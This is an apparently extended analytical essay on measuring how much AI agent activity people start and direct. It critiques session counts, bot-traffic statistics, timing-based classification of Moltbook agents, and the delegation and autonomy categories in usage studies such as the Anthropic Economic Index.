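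The figure counts sessions, so it does not show who starts most of the work. If automatic sessions average three times as many actions as sessions that people start, people start only 44% of the actions (70 / (70 + 3 × 30)). If they average a third as many, people start 88%. The wording is also unclear about whether the figure covers Cognition's own staff or all of its customers. Finally, the figure counts sessions started through the API as automatic, whereas x1agent's log would attribute them to a user.

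nader's explanation for the expected change is more useful than the forecast. When a test fails or a website slows down, the signal is already in a form that software can read. Often a person reads it, opens a session and types a prompt that tells the agent what the signal already said. nader describes this person as a relay between two systems.

If that is right, some human-started sessions involve very little human initiative. If the signal went straight to the AI system instead of through a person, the session would count as machine-started, with the same task and nearly the same instruction. But people can also decide not to relay a signal. A developer might ignore a failed test that they know is a nuisance, or notice that two alerts have the same cause. The share of human-started sessions would fall by the same amount whether the firm had automated away a pointless copying step or a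 useful check.

Messages from people make the count even harder. In Cognition's automation system, a user defines a trigger once, and Devin then handles each event as it arrives, including Slack messages if the trigger covers them. If an employee reports a bug in a channel with such a trigger, a session starts automatically, but it starts because a person described a problem and presumably wanted it fixed. The employee may not have known that Devin would handle it.

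A share of zero is also easy to produce. MarketScale's *Object Edge's 30-day AI agent field test* (2026) describes a company that ran its own agent for 30 days and logged 457 completed runs with no manual prompts. Under the nearest-trigger rule, people started 0% of the runs. The company had set out to run the agent autonomously, so the trial shows that an agent can keep running on schedules and events, but it doesn't show how much agents usually do so.

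Better figures would require little new technology. Since August 2026, Cognition has let customers filter sessions by the automation that started them (*Recent Updates*, 2026), and x1agent's log already distinguishes users from the scheduler. Firms that use such products can calculate what share of their activity people start. To make the results comparable, they would have to publish the number of actions as well as sessions, and say how they classify API calls.

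### Automated web traffic

Websites have counted automated visitors for much longer than anyone has counted agents' actions, so web traffic may offer an estimate. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a report by the cybersecurity firm Human Security, which analysed more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025. Traffic from AI systems nearly tripled over the year, while traffic from people grew by about 3%.

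| Type of AI traffic | Share of AI traffic | Growth in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers that collect training data | 68% for the year | more than 2 times |
| Scrapers that collect data for immediate use | 32% for the year | 7 times |
| Agents that carry out tasks in a browser | 1.7% in December | nearly 80 times |

These numbers show what kind of software sent the requests, but not whether a person wanted the result. If someone compares the price of a washing machine at 20 shops by opening the pages themselves, the shops record 20 human visits, whereas if they ask a chatbot to do it, the shops record 20 automated ones. The automated share of traffic therefore goes up as people move from searching to asking chatbots, even if machines don't start anything on their own.

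Visits in the scraper category start in very different ways. A chatbot may fetch a page because someone just asked about it, while a retailer's program may collect a competitor's prices every night. Human Security judged much of the scraping to be malicious and found that this part grew by nearly 47%. This information isn't enough to estimate how many automated visits began with a person's request. Crawlers for training data are a clearer case because they gather pages in bulk, not in answer to a particular question.

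Some bot directories try to explain why a bot visits a website. Dark Visitors' *What Is Devin?* tells website owners that Devin came because a user asked a question that their site could help answer. Known Agents' *What is Devin?* lists the trigger as "User action". This will often be correct, but nader's figures imply that a substantial minority of Devin's sessions start without a user action. A directory gives the whole bot one label, and the website can't see whether a developer's prompt or a failed test started the session behind a given visit.

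Human Security's data come only from its own customers, about 1,200 organisations. More than 95% of the AI traffic it saw went to retail, media and travel businesses. Malicious bots often disguise where they come from, so the firm may misclassify some of them.

### Guessing the trigger from timing

Without a log of triggers, an outsider may have only the times at which an agent acted, as was the case on Moltbook. Within days of its launch, agents seemed to be founding a religion, debating their own consciousness and publishing manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread widely, and many people took them as signs of machines acting on their own. But security researchers found that anyone could access the platform's database and post as any agent. They also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled a claimed 1.5 million agents.

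Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of activity by looking at the gaps between posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. To measure how even the gaps are, Li used the **coefficient of variation**:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their mean. Dividing it by the mean allows an agent that posts every four hours to be compared with one that posts once a day. The coefficient is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if they typically differ from the mean by as much as the mean itself.

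Li calculated this for every agent with at least five posts between late January and February 10, 2026.

| Coefficient | Li's category | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1.0 as human-influenced. Li classifies 15.3% of the 9,838 agents as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and leaves the rest undecided. Another 46,094 agents, or 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

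These are shares of agents, and shares of posts would differ. Autonomous agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for human-influenced agents. Autonomous agents make up 22% of the two groups combined, but they would have written 39% of the groups' posts if every agent had posted at its group's median rate.

A larger problem is that agents on a heartbeat don't have to post every time they wake. Suppose an agent wakes every hour and posts five times, with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours, and the average squared difference from it is (9 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4 = 27, so the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours. Dividing by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.3. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, although a timer woke it every time and the long gap arose because it had nothing to post for 12 wakes in a row.

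This isn't a peculiarity of one short sequence. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and each time has the same probability p of posting, regardless of what it did before. Over a long record, the mean gap is 1/p intervals and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so:

coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups has a coefficient of about 0.71, and one that posts at a quarter of them has a coefficient of about 0.87. Both fall in the mixed category. To get below 0.5, an agent must post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. The method therefore mainly identifies autonomous agents that post almost every time the timer fires, and misses more selective ones. In this simple model the coefficient stays below 1 in the long run, so a coefficient well above 1 over a long record suggests that the posts come in clusters. A person could cause the clusters,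 but so could a busy discussion or an unreliable internet connection.

The method can also make the opposite mistake and classify an agent as autonomous when a person prompted every post. If an owner prompts an agent to post at about nine each morning, with gaps of 23, 25, 24 and 24 hours, the coefficient is 0.03, which would count as very regular. Li acknowledges that people could imitate a heartbeat by prompting at regular times, but they might also prompt regularly just because they have regular habits.

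### The shutdown as a test

Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, so Li used an outage instead. The security breach forced Moltbook offline on January 31. When the site came back on February 3, it had reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents with people behind them came back first, which would support using irregular timing as a sign of human involvement.

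The 36.9% matches an earlier classification that is still in Li's paper, which covered 7,807 agents with as few as three posts each and found 2,877 of them irregular. Li's main classification gives 54.8%. Using that figure instead would shrink the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, but even that might not be right, since the 87.7% probably comes from the earlier classification too. Li would need to recalculate both figures from the same set of agents.

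The outage may also have created some of the irregularity. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but not the long gap that the shutdown caused. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. If an agent that posts exactly every four hours had ten normal gaps and one caused by the shutdown, its coefficient would be about 1.5 with a 44-hour gap and about 1.9 with a 68-hour gap, so it would be counted as irregular in both cases.

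The gap left by the shutdown would affect the agents that returned quickly more than the rest. An agent that posted before the shutdown and again just after it has this long gap in its record, but an agent that stopped posting before the shutdown, or joined later, doesn't. Irregular timing would therefore probably be more common among the first agents to return, even if people were no more involved with them than with any others.

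It is also unclear what the test should have shown. If every owner had to reconnect their agent, a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that they were writing the posts or choosing when to make them. Li also reports that autonomous agents rose to 47.9% of those active in the days after the restart, and attributes this to heartbeat agents resuming before people did because they needed no manual reconnection. That contradicts the account of the first six hours. Li takes both results as support for the method, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

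The content of posts offered another possible check. If people were behind the irregular agents, those agents' posts might contain more advertising, more signs of completing an assigned task, or more forced talk about being an AI. The earlier data showed a small relationship of this kind, with average content scores rising from 0.057 among very regular agents to 0.118 among very irregular ones. The full data showed no statistically significant relationship, with an association of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

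Li interprets this result as showing that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, since an agent can advertise on a timer and a person can prompt a thoughtful essay. But we would also expect this result if timing were a poor guide to human influence. The content check relied mostly on matching patterns of words, which is a crude method, so its failure doesn't settle which explanation is right. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

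### Machines with irregular timing

Zerhoudi and colleagues later collected a much larger set of Moltbook data, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to March 9. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of that period, they classed 99 as irregular, meaning their coefficient was 0.7 or more.

No person could have produced most of this activity by hand. The typical gap between an agent's actions was under four minutes and often under one, and about a quarter of all gaps were shorter than a second. The most active agent took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that these agents work in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, as batch-processing software does.

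A heartbeat timer can easily cause this pattern. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and writes three comments one second apart. Its gaps are 1 second, 1 second and 1,798 seconds, repeating. The coefficient of variation is about 1.4, even though the timer is perfectly regular and nobody prompts the agent.

The result shows that fully automated agents can act at irregular times, so irregular timing alone can't show that a person was involved. It doesn't directly refute Li's numbers, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted posts and comments together. Li used only posts, partly because agents often comment in reaction to something and would look irregular for that reason. The 100 most active agents are also an unusual group.

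Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, makes a similar point in reply to Li, arguing that regular timing can be conclusive. If an account posts exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week, a human user is unlikely to be doing it. Irregular posting is weaker evidence of a human user, because an agent may also run off schedule. Another user may mention it, an outside event may wake it, a failed request may cause it to try again later, or its owner's laptop may shut down.

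This seems right for the kind of regularity Lewis describes, which is much stricter than a coefficient under 0.5 calculated from as few as four gaps. Even that regularity only proves that software sent the posts on a schedule, and a person could have written them in advance.

Lewis instead looks for gaps between comments that are too short for a person. One agent, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in 11 days, and 19% of them came less than a second after the one before. In the most extreme cases, two comments of 500 characters or more appeared a few milliseconds apart. Such short gaps are much better evidence of automation than an even rhythm, and they can also identify agents with irregular timing. This method can't identify slow agents, because a person and a machine are equally capable of waiting an hour between comments.

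A person can also be in charge of very fast activity. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on a single day. These made up 32% of all comments in the initial period. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one human operator running a script, although a later comparison of the comments' wording left open whether there were several operators. Someone had evidently decided to flood the site with automated comments.

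These uncertainties matter for the most famous claim about Moltbook, that people were behind its viral stories. Li traced six of the stories to the first agent to post each one. Three of those agents had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous, which Li treats as important evidence. But only 15.3% of all classified agents were autonomous, so a random pick of four would include no autonomous agents about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). Finding none among these four is therefore weak evidence that people were behind the stories, even if every label is correct.

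Other evidence does point to people in some cases. Li cites an investigation by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, which found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. This kind of tracing is slow, but unlike a coefficient, it identifies a particular person or post.

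Correctly identifying who started a run may still leave open the more interesting question of who decided what the agent would do. Lewis quotes a post by an agent called S1nth, saying its owner had told it to go and post while he scrolled. If that account is accurate, a person started the run, and a method that labelled the agent human-influenced would be right. But the owner left the agent to decide what to write.

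## How usage studies separate directive from autonomous use

The timing of a post can't show how much a person left to the agent, but the text of a conversation often can. Several companies now use language models to read large numbers of conversations and label how people divide the work with an AI system. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the label closest to what S1nth's owner did, "directive". Readers could mistake a rise in the share of directive conversations for evidence that AI systems are doing more on their own initiative, so it matters what the label covers.

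### Five types of conversation

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, into five types. The conversations came from one week in December 2024.

| Type | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a complete task with minimal interaction | "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" |
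| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly reports what happened when they tried the result | Asks for help with an error in a Python script, then reports the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the output over several exchanges | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation, not a finished task | "Can you explain how neural networks work?" |
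| Validation | Augmentation | Has Claude check their own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query they wrote is correct |

The two groups come from economics, where automation means technology that substitutes for human labour and augmentation means technology that complements it. Anthropic's online dashboard for the Index describes the choice as whether people prefer to "collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude".

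The Index classifies feedback loops as automation even though the person can send many messages. Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority of these loops were about coding, with the user repeatedly passing error messages back to Claude. Someone who pastes in ten errors has given ten inputs without deciding much, rather like the relay between two systems that nader describes. A count of prompts would make this conversation look closely steered, while the Index treats it as one in which Claude does the work.

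A language model reads each conversation, writes two or three sentences of reasoning, and labels the conversation with the type that appears most often. If a person asks four questions about how databases work and then has Claude build one, the label will probably be "learning", and the figures will not show that the person handed Claude a task at the end.

Human raters checked 150 of the labels and judged 90.7% of them to be the best choice. That is decent for a task with five options, but the raters could only look at conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and those may differ from ordinary ones. Handa and colleagues also point out that a user may heavily edit Claude's answer after copying it out of the chat, in which case a conversation that looks directive was part of a more collaborative process.

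### Where feedback loops belong

The reported split between automation and augmentation depends on which category includes feedback loops. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reuses data from the Index and reports that 78.7% of interactions are augmentation and 21.3% are automation. It presents this as consistent with Anthropic's own analysis and as a challenge to the idea that AI is a "job killer". But it counts feedback loops, which make up 32.5% of all interactions, as augmentation. Anthropic counts them as automation, which would raise automation's share of the same data to 53.8%.

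Feedback loops also make up a much larger share of that total than of Anthropic's, where they were about 14% of conversations in the first data. This is probably because *The AI Skills Shift* counts 3,364 task-level patterns, so a task that few people bring to Claude may count as much as a very common one.

Anthropic has not used the term "feedback loop" entirely consistently. The June 2026 edition of the Index illustrates it with someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the 2025 definitions, this looks like task iteration, because the person is refining the output to their own taste rather than reporting an error from a computer. If the classifier follows the newer example, some conversations that used to count as augmentation now count as automation.

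### From 27% to 39% and back to 32%

Handa and colleagues first reported a split of 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Anthropic's later reports give 56% and 41% for the same period, and the rest fit none of the five types.

| Data from | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

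*The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), presented the August figures in September 2025. It was the first edition in which automation exceeded augmentation, and it described users as entrusting Claude with more autonomy.

They offered several explanations. Better models may get things right the first time, so users need fewer follow-ups. Consistent with this, the share of tasks that involved creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share that involved fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Users may also have learned that they could hand over whole tasks. Finally, the mix of people using Claude may have changed.

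Feedback loops appear to have fallen from about 14% to 10% over the same months, based on subtracting the directive share from all automation. So perhaps a third of the 12-point rise in directive use came from feedback loops. A user who once had to paste in three errors, and now gets a working program on the first try, moves from "feedback loop" to "directive" without delegating anything new.

Another part of the rise came from the model used to label the conversations. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, which put the automation share for August at 49%. When they reran the same conversations with the older Sonnet 3.7, the share was 45%. They had good grounds for calling the change real, because directive use still rose significantly with the older model, and it rose across many kinds of work. But the four-point difference between the two models is half of the total increase in automation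 since the first report.

In its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic found that augmentation had moved back ahead of automation by November, at 52% to 45%. This change is harder to interpret because Anthropic had also switched classifiers again, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic notes that such switches tend to have modest effects, but the drop in automation was only four points, the same as the effect of the previous switch. The fall in directive conversations was larger, at seven points, so at least some of it is probably real.

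Anthropic suggests that product changes between August and November may have encouraged people to stay involved. During that time, Claude.ai gained file creation, memory across conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. Most of the increase in augmentation was in task iteration, as one would expect if people were getting a draft document back and then asking for changes. But file creation also makes it easier to request a finished spreadsheet in a single message.

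Anthropic still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, since 45% was higher than the 41% at the start. But its March 2026 report, which used data from February, found that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again, this time because of small increases in validation and learning.

The same report weakens one of the explanations for the 2025 rise, that people learn to delegate through experience. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else and found that the experienced users were much less likely to use Claude directively and more likely to iterate with it. Anthropic says this counts against its own earlier hypothesis. It warns that early adopters may always have been different, and that the comparison leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up.

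### Work that moves out of the chat window

Businesses that use Claude through the API have a much higher share of automated use than Claude.ai users. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues labelled 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. In November, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

Much of this difference is probably real. A company's software can send Claude a customer's complaint, receive a category for it, and pass the category to another program without anyone having a conversation. But the records also differ. Anthropic can't reliably join API requests into sessions, so the classifier receives one prompt and one response at a time. Suppose a user spends ten messages improving a report in some company's writing app. On Claude.ai the classifier would receive all ten and label the conversation "task iteration". Through the API it might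 receive only the sixth, a request to shorten the second paragraph, and the shorter paragraph Claude returned, which together look like a complete task with no back-and-forth.

Automation in the API data then fell sharply in February 2026. One possible cause is Claude Code, which by then made up a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a coding job into many small calls, and a call from the middle of a job may look like part of a back-and-forth exchange even if the person sent only one prompt.

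Anthropic also reports that coding has been moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API. A chart of chat conversations alone can miss most of the effect. With November's split, 100 chat conversations would include 45 automated and 52 augmented ones. If 10 of the augmented ones moved to Claude Code and each became a single automated task, automation would make up 55% of all the work but only 50% of the remaining chats (45 / 90). If new users also arrived with simple questions, the automated share of chats could fall even as people delegated more overall. Something like this may have happened in February, when personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations.

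### A separate rating for autonomy

The five types describe how much back-and-forth there is but not how much Claude gets to decide, so in January 2026 Anthropic added a rating for that, from 1 to 5. Claude reads the transcript and estimates how far the user has delegated decision-making. This scale is different from the 1-to-10 autonomy score for individual actions in Anthropic's February study.

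Anthropic's example of the difference is the request "Translate this paragraph into French". It is fully directive, because the user asks once and gets the result. But the paragraph already settles nearly everything about the answer, so the autonomy rating is low. The other combinations are also easy to imagine:

| | Little for Claude to decide | Much for Claude to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Translate a paragraph | Design a website for a bakery |
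| Many exchanges | Make a series of exact edits that a lawyer dictates | Develop a game from a player's loose suggestions |

The directive share and the autonomy rating also diverge in the data. In November 2025, API records were twice as likely as Claude.ai conversations to be directive, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Businesses seem to use the API for many narrow jobs, such as sorting emails into predefined categories. In February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly, and the autonomy rating also rose. Anyone using the directive share to track how much Claude decides would have got the direction of that change wrong.

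Anthropic compared its new classifiers' ratings with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of transcripts and describes the results as directionally accurate, not exact. Very different activities can also have similar average ratings. Requests for software development and for help with everyday life both averaged about 3.5, although Claude estimated that the software tasks would take a person nearly twice as long.

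### The same blog post in two products

The June 2026 edition of the Index used the rating to compare Claude Code with Claude's chat and Cowork products. Anthropic sorted conversations by their main output. Calculations, translations and short answers had the lowest ratings, while websites, games and presentations had some of the highest. For 26 of the 31 output types, the average rating was higher in Claude Code.

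Across all conversations, the gap was 0.37 points. About a third of it arose because people used Claude Code for different things, and the rest, roughly 0.25 points, because they delegated more when asking for the same kinds of output.

For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Over 13 rounds, a person can choose the angle, reject an opening and fix the tone. With one prompt, Claude has to decide whatever the prompt leaves open, though that may be little if the prompt is backed by detailed standing instructions, as in the *Codified Context* project.

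Claude Code users also tend to choose stronger models, with Opus serving 54% of their sessions compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. To check whether this explained the gap, Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, and Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems right, but people also choose the product to suit the task. Someone who wants to discuss a draft will open the chat, and someone who wants a finished file may open Claude Code, so the gap doesn't show that the same person would delegate more after switching products.

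### Different scales, different majorities

A newer study of Claude.ai, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found far less autonomous use, largely because it measured something different. It examined 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, using a five-level scale of human agency that runs from the AI acting alone, through equal partnership, to complete human control. It labelled 72% of conversations as level four, where the human leads and the AI assists, and only 18.2% as one of the two most AI-driven levels.

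In Anthropic's most recent detailed split for the same product, from November, 32% of conversations were classified as directive and 45% as automation. People may have changed their habits in the meantime, but the definitions alone could explain a gap of this size. For example, someone who asks Claude to convert a document to Markdown has handed over a complete task, which makes the conversation directive. But they have also decided exactly what they want, so it would be just as reasonable to say that they lead and Claude assists.

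Most users in the study gave Claude fairly loose goals, and in 41% of conversations they asked for the whole output at once, the lowest level of the scale for breaking a task into steps. Shao and colleagues call this habit "autonomous delegation". Judged by how they phrase requests, then, the same users mostly delegate, even though they mostly lead on the study's measure of agency.

The most AI-driven uses were making presentations (58.7% in the bottom two levels), converting document formats (53.3%) and creating spreadsheets (42.9%). This fits poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that being able to create files made people more collaborative. The list also mixes two very different kinds of delegation, since Claude has little to decide when converting a file but, according to the June edition of the Index, a lot when making a presentation.

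We have less reason to trust these labels than the Index's. For each measure, Shao and colleagues compared a model's labels with their own on ten sample conversations. Agreement was initially 56%, and they revised the model's instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. Because they fitted the instructions to those ten conversations, the final agreement doesn't show how well the labels work on the other quarter of a million.

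OpenAI's researchers sorted ChatGPT messages into three categories by what the user wants back. According to a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, **asking** means seeking information or advice to support a decision, **doing** means requesting a finished piece of work, and **expressing** means sharing feelings or role-playing. According to a summary from the United Nations University, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Doing made up 56% of work messages.

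OpenAI's "doing" sounds like Anthropic's "directive", but OpenAI classifies messages and Anthropic classifies conversations. If someone sends 13 messages to get a blog post right, each asking for a new version, OpenAI's scheme would count 13 doing messages and Anthropic's would count one conversation of task iteration. If that person learned to get the post right with one prompt, the number of doing messages would fall and the directive share would rise. OpenAI's "asking" overlaps more closely with Anthropic's "learning", though a request to check one's own work could count as either asking or doing.

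Microsoft's *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026) describes four modes, based on how a person engages with the work and how much they use the agent: delegation, collaboration, asking and exploration. Separating engagement from agent use is sensible because a person can hand a task to an agent and still think hard about it. A separate Microsoft list describes stages in how software teams work: author, editor, director and orchestrator. A director writes a specification and hands off entire tasks for the AI to carry out in the background. This is directive use, but writing the specification involves a good deal of human decision-making.

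### Who starts a directive conversation

None of these schemes was designed to measure who starts the work. Every conversation on Claude.ai, directive or not, begins when a person asks for something, so when the directive share rose from 27% to 39%, the share that people started stayed at 100% under the nearest-trigger rule.

The amount of human input per conversation probably fell. If a directive conversation has one prompt and any other type has five, 100 conversations contain 392 prompts when 27% are directive (27 + 73 × 5) and 344 when 39% are. People send about 12% fewer prompts but start the same amount of work. If delegating saves them time and they start 20 more conversations, they send about 413 prompts, which is more than before. A rise in directive use is therefore evidence of more delegation, and it is compatible with people starting more work than before.

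*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, calls directive use "doing-for", because the system follows the user's intention, and contrasts it with "doing-with". On this description, an action that nobody asked the agent to take would fall outside directive use rather than being an extreme form of it.

API traffic is harder to interpret because the user message may come from a program. If half of the small firm's 10 staff prompts are directive, and each run counts as a conversation, the directive share is 50%. Each of the 24 hourly checks is a complete instruction with no further exchange, so a classifier would probably label them all directive, and including them would raise the share to 85% (29 / 34). People did start a smaller part of the activity in this case, but the share would rise by the same amount if the staff had sent 24 more one-off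 requests themselves, and the label can't distinguish between the two.

A single directive request can also set up later work that no person starts. In one example from *Incorporating Machine-Others*, a user tells an agent to manage their calendar by adding meetings from department emails. If 200 such emails arrive over the next year, each may start a run while the user is doing something else. In a study of conversations, all of this appears as one directive exchange, labeled the same as a request to add a single meeting.

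## Who makes the decisions once work is under way

An agent has almost nothing to decide when it adds one meeting to a calendar, but a great deal when it manages the calendar for a year. Both jobs can begin with one directive request, so researchers have to look at the choices made after the request to find out who decides. Computational linguists worked on a version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they tried to determine who leads a conversation.

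### Leading the conversation and leading the task

In ordinary conversation, the lead passes back and forth. In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, Walker and Whittaker (1990) tested rules for telling who has the lead at any point. They took the rules from Whittaker and Stenton's *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988), a study of phone calls about software problems, and applied them to 1,862 speaking turns. All the speakers were people, but the aim was to help build better advice programs. Many such programs at the time were hard to use, partly because people couldn't ask the questions they wanted answered.

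| Utterance | Who controls the conversation |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
| Command | The speaker |
| Question | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or command |
| Acknowledgement, such as "okay" or "uh-huh" | The hearer |

In some of the conversations, an expert told an apprentice how to assemble a plastic water pump. The expert controlled 91% of the speaking turns, although the apprentice did the assembly. Experts controlled 60% of the turns in financial advice on a radio show and 51% in software support. The pump conversations are the closest to work with an agent, and they show that one party can do nearly all the work while the other stays in control.

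*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, by Chu-Carroll and Brown, distinguishes controlling a conversation from deciding what to do. A speaker has the **dialogue initiative** when they lead the conversation to establish a shared belief, for example that a plan won't work, and the **task initiative** when they propose what the parties should do.

In their example, a student wants to take a course in natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. The adviser could reply in several ways:

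| The adviser's reply | Control (Walker and Whittaker) | Dialogue initiative | Task initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the teacher | Student | Student | Student |
| Says the student lacks a prerequisite | Adviser | Adviser | Student |
| Says so and proposes another course | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser |

Walker and Whittaker's rules can't distinguish an adviser who only points out a problem from one who also proposes a new plan. Chu-Carroll and Brown found that this difference was common when they labelled 1,042 speaking turns in which a "manager" and a "system" planned how to move goods by train. The system led the conversation in 30% of the turns but led the task in only 4%.

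The labels for task initiative were also less reliable. Three coders labelled about a tenth of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. By a common guideline, anything under 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown point out that kappa is unreliable when one label is much more common than the other. If each coder assigned task initiative to the system in 4% of turns, two coders would agree about 92% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean they agreed about 97% of the time.

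The 3% of turns on which the coders disagreed is nearly as large as the 4% in which the system led the task. Every disagreement must also involve a turn that one coder attributed to the system. The coders could therefore agree on almost every turn and still be unreliable on the rare ones that matter most to someone studying machine initiative.

### How Anthropic assigns decisions

Rules about utterances are of little use for a coding agent, which may take 40 actions after a prompt without discussing any of them. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic therefore counted decisions. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcript of each session and did the following:

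1. It listed all the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use, which commands to run).
3. It assigned each decision either to the person or to Claude.

Each session has two scores, the person's share of the planning decisions and their share of the execution decisions. If the person made three of four planning decisions and two of ten execution decisions, the planning score is 75% and the execution score is 20%.

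Across about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, the scores for people's share of the decisions averaged about 70% for planning and 20% for execution. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and Claude decides how.

These are averages of session scores, so they don't mean that people made 70% of all planning decisions. Suppose a person makes both planning decisions in one session and eight of the 20 in another. The session scores are 100% and 40%, which average 70%, but the person made only 10 of the 22 decisions, or 45%. This difference could matter because session lengths vary so much. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averages more than 100 actions per prompt, and each of those sessions counts the same as one with a handful of small edits.

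The scores also depend on how finely the model divides the work, and there is no obviously correct level of detail. If it lists four execution decisions by the person and 16 by Claude, the person's share is 20%. If it groups Claude's 16 decisions from the same session into four larger ones, the person's share is 50%.

The validation gives limited reassurance on these points. The automatic records that Anthropic used to check some of its labels don't show who made a decision. Anthropic also says that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on "the majority" of sessions, which could mean anything over half. This agreement suggests that the labels aren't random, but both models could make the same mistake, such as crediting people with everything they approve.

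Public data would allow a better check. Anthropic uses sessions from SWE-chat as examples of its ratings, so researchers could read some of the same sessions and compare their view of who decided what with Claude's. Baumann and colleagues compared several models' labels for SWE-chat sessions with those of human experts before choosing a model to label the rest, but their labels cover simpler questions, such as whether a user was pushing back.

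Anyone measuring who makes the decisions would first need to check who wrote the messages. *RealSWE* (2026) examined opening requests from SWE-chat and found that more than half of those it reviewed were text that an agent had produced or a tool had inserted, though the logs recorded all of it as coming from the user. A classifier that relied on the "user" label could attribute software's decisions to people. The problem may be smaller in Anthropic's data, which exclude scripted use.

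Some decisions never appear in the transcript. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 59% of developers said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 73% said they match the model to the difficulty of the task. A developer who keeps the hardest part of a project and gives the agent the rest has made an important planning decision, but the transcript would show only the agent's part.

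SWE-chat also measures who wrote the code that developers kept, but this is a poor guide to who decided what the code should do. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent wrote more than 99% of the kept code in 41% of sessions. Even in these sessions, the most common type of user, at 37%, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Another type, the "vague requester", leaves decisions to the agent. Both types can end up with code that the agent wrote entirely.

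### Decisions and the number of actions

Anthropic also compared its decision scores with the number of actions Claude took per turn, which averages about ten. Claude took about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself.

This is expected, because a person who dictates each edit has to keep sending prompts, while an agent that plans its own work can continue for longer. But different kinds of task could explain part of the difference, since people may dictate small corrections and leave Claude to plan whole programs. A long chain of actions also doesn't show that Claude did the planning, since experts' prompts set off longer chains than novices' do.

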